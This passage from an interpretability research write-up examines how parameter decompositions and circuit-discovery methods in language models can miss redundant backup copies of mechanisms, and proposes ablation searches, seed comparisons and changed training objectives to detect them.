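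It takes much less compute to remove the known primary first and then ablate the remaining components one at a time, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did with the name movers. The number of runs then grows linearly with the number of components. If there is a third copy, however, removing the primary and one backup still leaves the output intact, so the researcher would have to remove several components before the search could find any of the copies.

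A halving search might be faster still when removing a credited subcomponent X harms the circuit but not the full model. With X removed, the researcher switches off half of the uncredited subcomponents. If the output fails, that half contains an essential piece of the copy, and the researcher divides it again. About 14 rounds would narrow the search of the VPD decomposition to one subcomponent. This is a standard search strategy, but nobody appears to have tried it here. It can stall if two hidden copies lie in different halves, because switching off either half leaves the other copy working. It also cannot locate a copy within Δ, which the decomposition does not divide.

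*Every Ablation Is a Dose* varied the signal of two neurons that together produce much of a model's true-or-false judgement. Disturbing both changed the later counterweights more than disturbing either one, and at low doses the change exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. The paper attributes this excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is disturbed. Joint damage can therefore exceed the sum of the separate effects without any component switching on as a backup.

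### Repeating the decomposition from other starting points

If chance determines which of two equal copies gets credit, repeated decompositions should sometimes credit different ones. With even odds and independent runs, five runs would credit each copy at least once about 94 per cent of the time. If one copy has a 90 per cent chance of being credited in each run, that figure falls to 41 per cent. If one copy always incurs a lower sparsity penalty, every run would credit it, and their agreement would not show whether another copy exists.

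Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and several kinds of transcoder with five random seeds each, and compared how closely each method's runs agreed. The table gives the average cosine similarities.

| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.44 |
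| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.61 |

The VPD runs agree far more than untrained decompositions do, but they are not close to identical. Vigouroux and Sharkey give the runs' read figure as 0.51.

The transcoders agreed more when they had to match every layer. That is what one would expect if matching only the final output leaves a method free to choose between copies, but it also leaves many other choices open. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several reasons why seeds can differ, and redundancy is not among them:

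- A run may invent a mechanism that gives the right output but has nothing to do with the original one.
- The directions that two matrices use to communicate may drift together, so that they still work with each other.
- A mechanism with several dimensions has many equally good divisions into rank-one pieces.
- On narrow data, one run may merge subcomponents that another keeps apart.
- Training may stop before the decomposition has converged.

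Bushnaq and colleagues also think a network may have a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one, so they regard agreement between seeds as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

Agreement was stronger for the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model, where Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the targeted decomposition with two seeds. The read directions were especially similar. The two researchers also decomposed each prompt separately and found strong matches for 69 of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition. These results make an arbitrary choice between equal copies less likely for these prompts.

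The results of circuit discovery can vary much more. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) repeatedly searched for circuits that complete the name task. Each circuit used less than 3.5 per cent of the connections. Together they used 6,560 connections, of which only 20 appeared in every circuit. The paper takes this as a sign of both redundancy in the network and the lack of a unique answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews work reporting that even small networks trained on simple logical functions can have several circuits that make no errors. Counting the different circuits therefore does not give the number of copies.

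The animacy circuits, by contrast, shared 80 to 100 per cent of their connections across three runs, measured as the overlap divided by all the connections in either circuit. The search that found them scores connections using gradients, so chance has less influence on which copy it selects than in a trained decomposition.

Seed comparison is therefore most useful for suggesting candidates for joint ablation. If run 1 credits A and run 2 credits B, a researcher can subtract each separately from the original weights W, then subtract both together. But A and B might be two versions of the same subcomponent. If they are identical, subtracting both gives W − 2UVᵀ, which removes the mechanism and adds its negative. That could do enough damage to be mistaken for evidence of redundancy, so the researcher needs to check how much A and B overlap and subtract the shared part only once.

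### Changing the objective to credit every copy

Researchers could also change the training objective so that it stops discarding copies. Nobody appears to have tested any of the changes below for this purpose.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing each fixed causal importance with a cut-off that depends on how much detail the reader wants. One decomposition could then give a short list of the most important subcomponents or a longer list that reproduces the output more accurately. They propose this for flexibility, but it should also reveal an active second copy once the list is detailed enough. In the example with 8 points per copy, that happens when the penalty per copy falls below 0.00033 nats. A dormant backup would not appear at any setting, because crediting it never improves the fit.

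A different approach would be to charge only once for a group of interchangeable components. Bushnaq and colleagues already use a description-length formula to group subcomponents after training:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

sᵢ is the number of positions where component i gets credit, k is the number of components, rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in component i, and α sets the cost of each piece. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one component out of k, which is about 13.3 bits for 9,972 components. For two copies with one piece each, the costs are as follows.

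| What the list contains | Bits per position |
|---|---|
| One copy | 13.3 + α |
| Both copies as separate components | 26.6 + 2α |
| Both copies as one component | 13.3 + 2α |

Listing both copies separately doubles the cost, but grouping them adds only α. The existing procedure would always group two copies that get credit at the same positions. It cannot group a credited copy with one that never gets credit, so training would have to change. For example, the penalty could depend only on the highest causal importance in each group. The method would then need to learn which components are interchangeable. It would also need to penalise group size, because otherwise unrelated components could join a group without increasing the penalty.

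The most direct change would be to test reconstruction with the primary removed. At each training step, the method would delete a credited component A from both the original network and the masked one, and require their outputs to match. If B takes over in the original, the masked network needs B too. In the example, leaving B uncredited would add up to 0.690 nats of reconstruction error when A is missing, compared with 0.00033 when A is present. This would also catch dormant backups, because the original network would be running without its primary.

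Removing only one component at a time could still create enough pressure to credit B. If the method chose at random among the 205 subcomponents credited at an average position, it would remove A once in 205 steps on average. Crediting B would save about 0.0034 nats on average, roughly three times VPD's average penalty of 0.0011. With three copies, removing one at a time would create enough pressure to credit only two of them.

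This objective would also lengthen the list for reasons unrelated to redundancy. In the princess example, ablating one subcomponent makes the model predict "his", so the masked network would need whatever supports "his" to reproduce that change. The method could keep the ordinary list short by calculating a separate set of causal importances for each ablation. A researcher would then have one list for the intact network and another for each ablation, but every training step would require extra runs of both networks.
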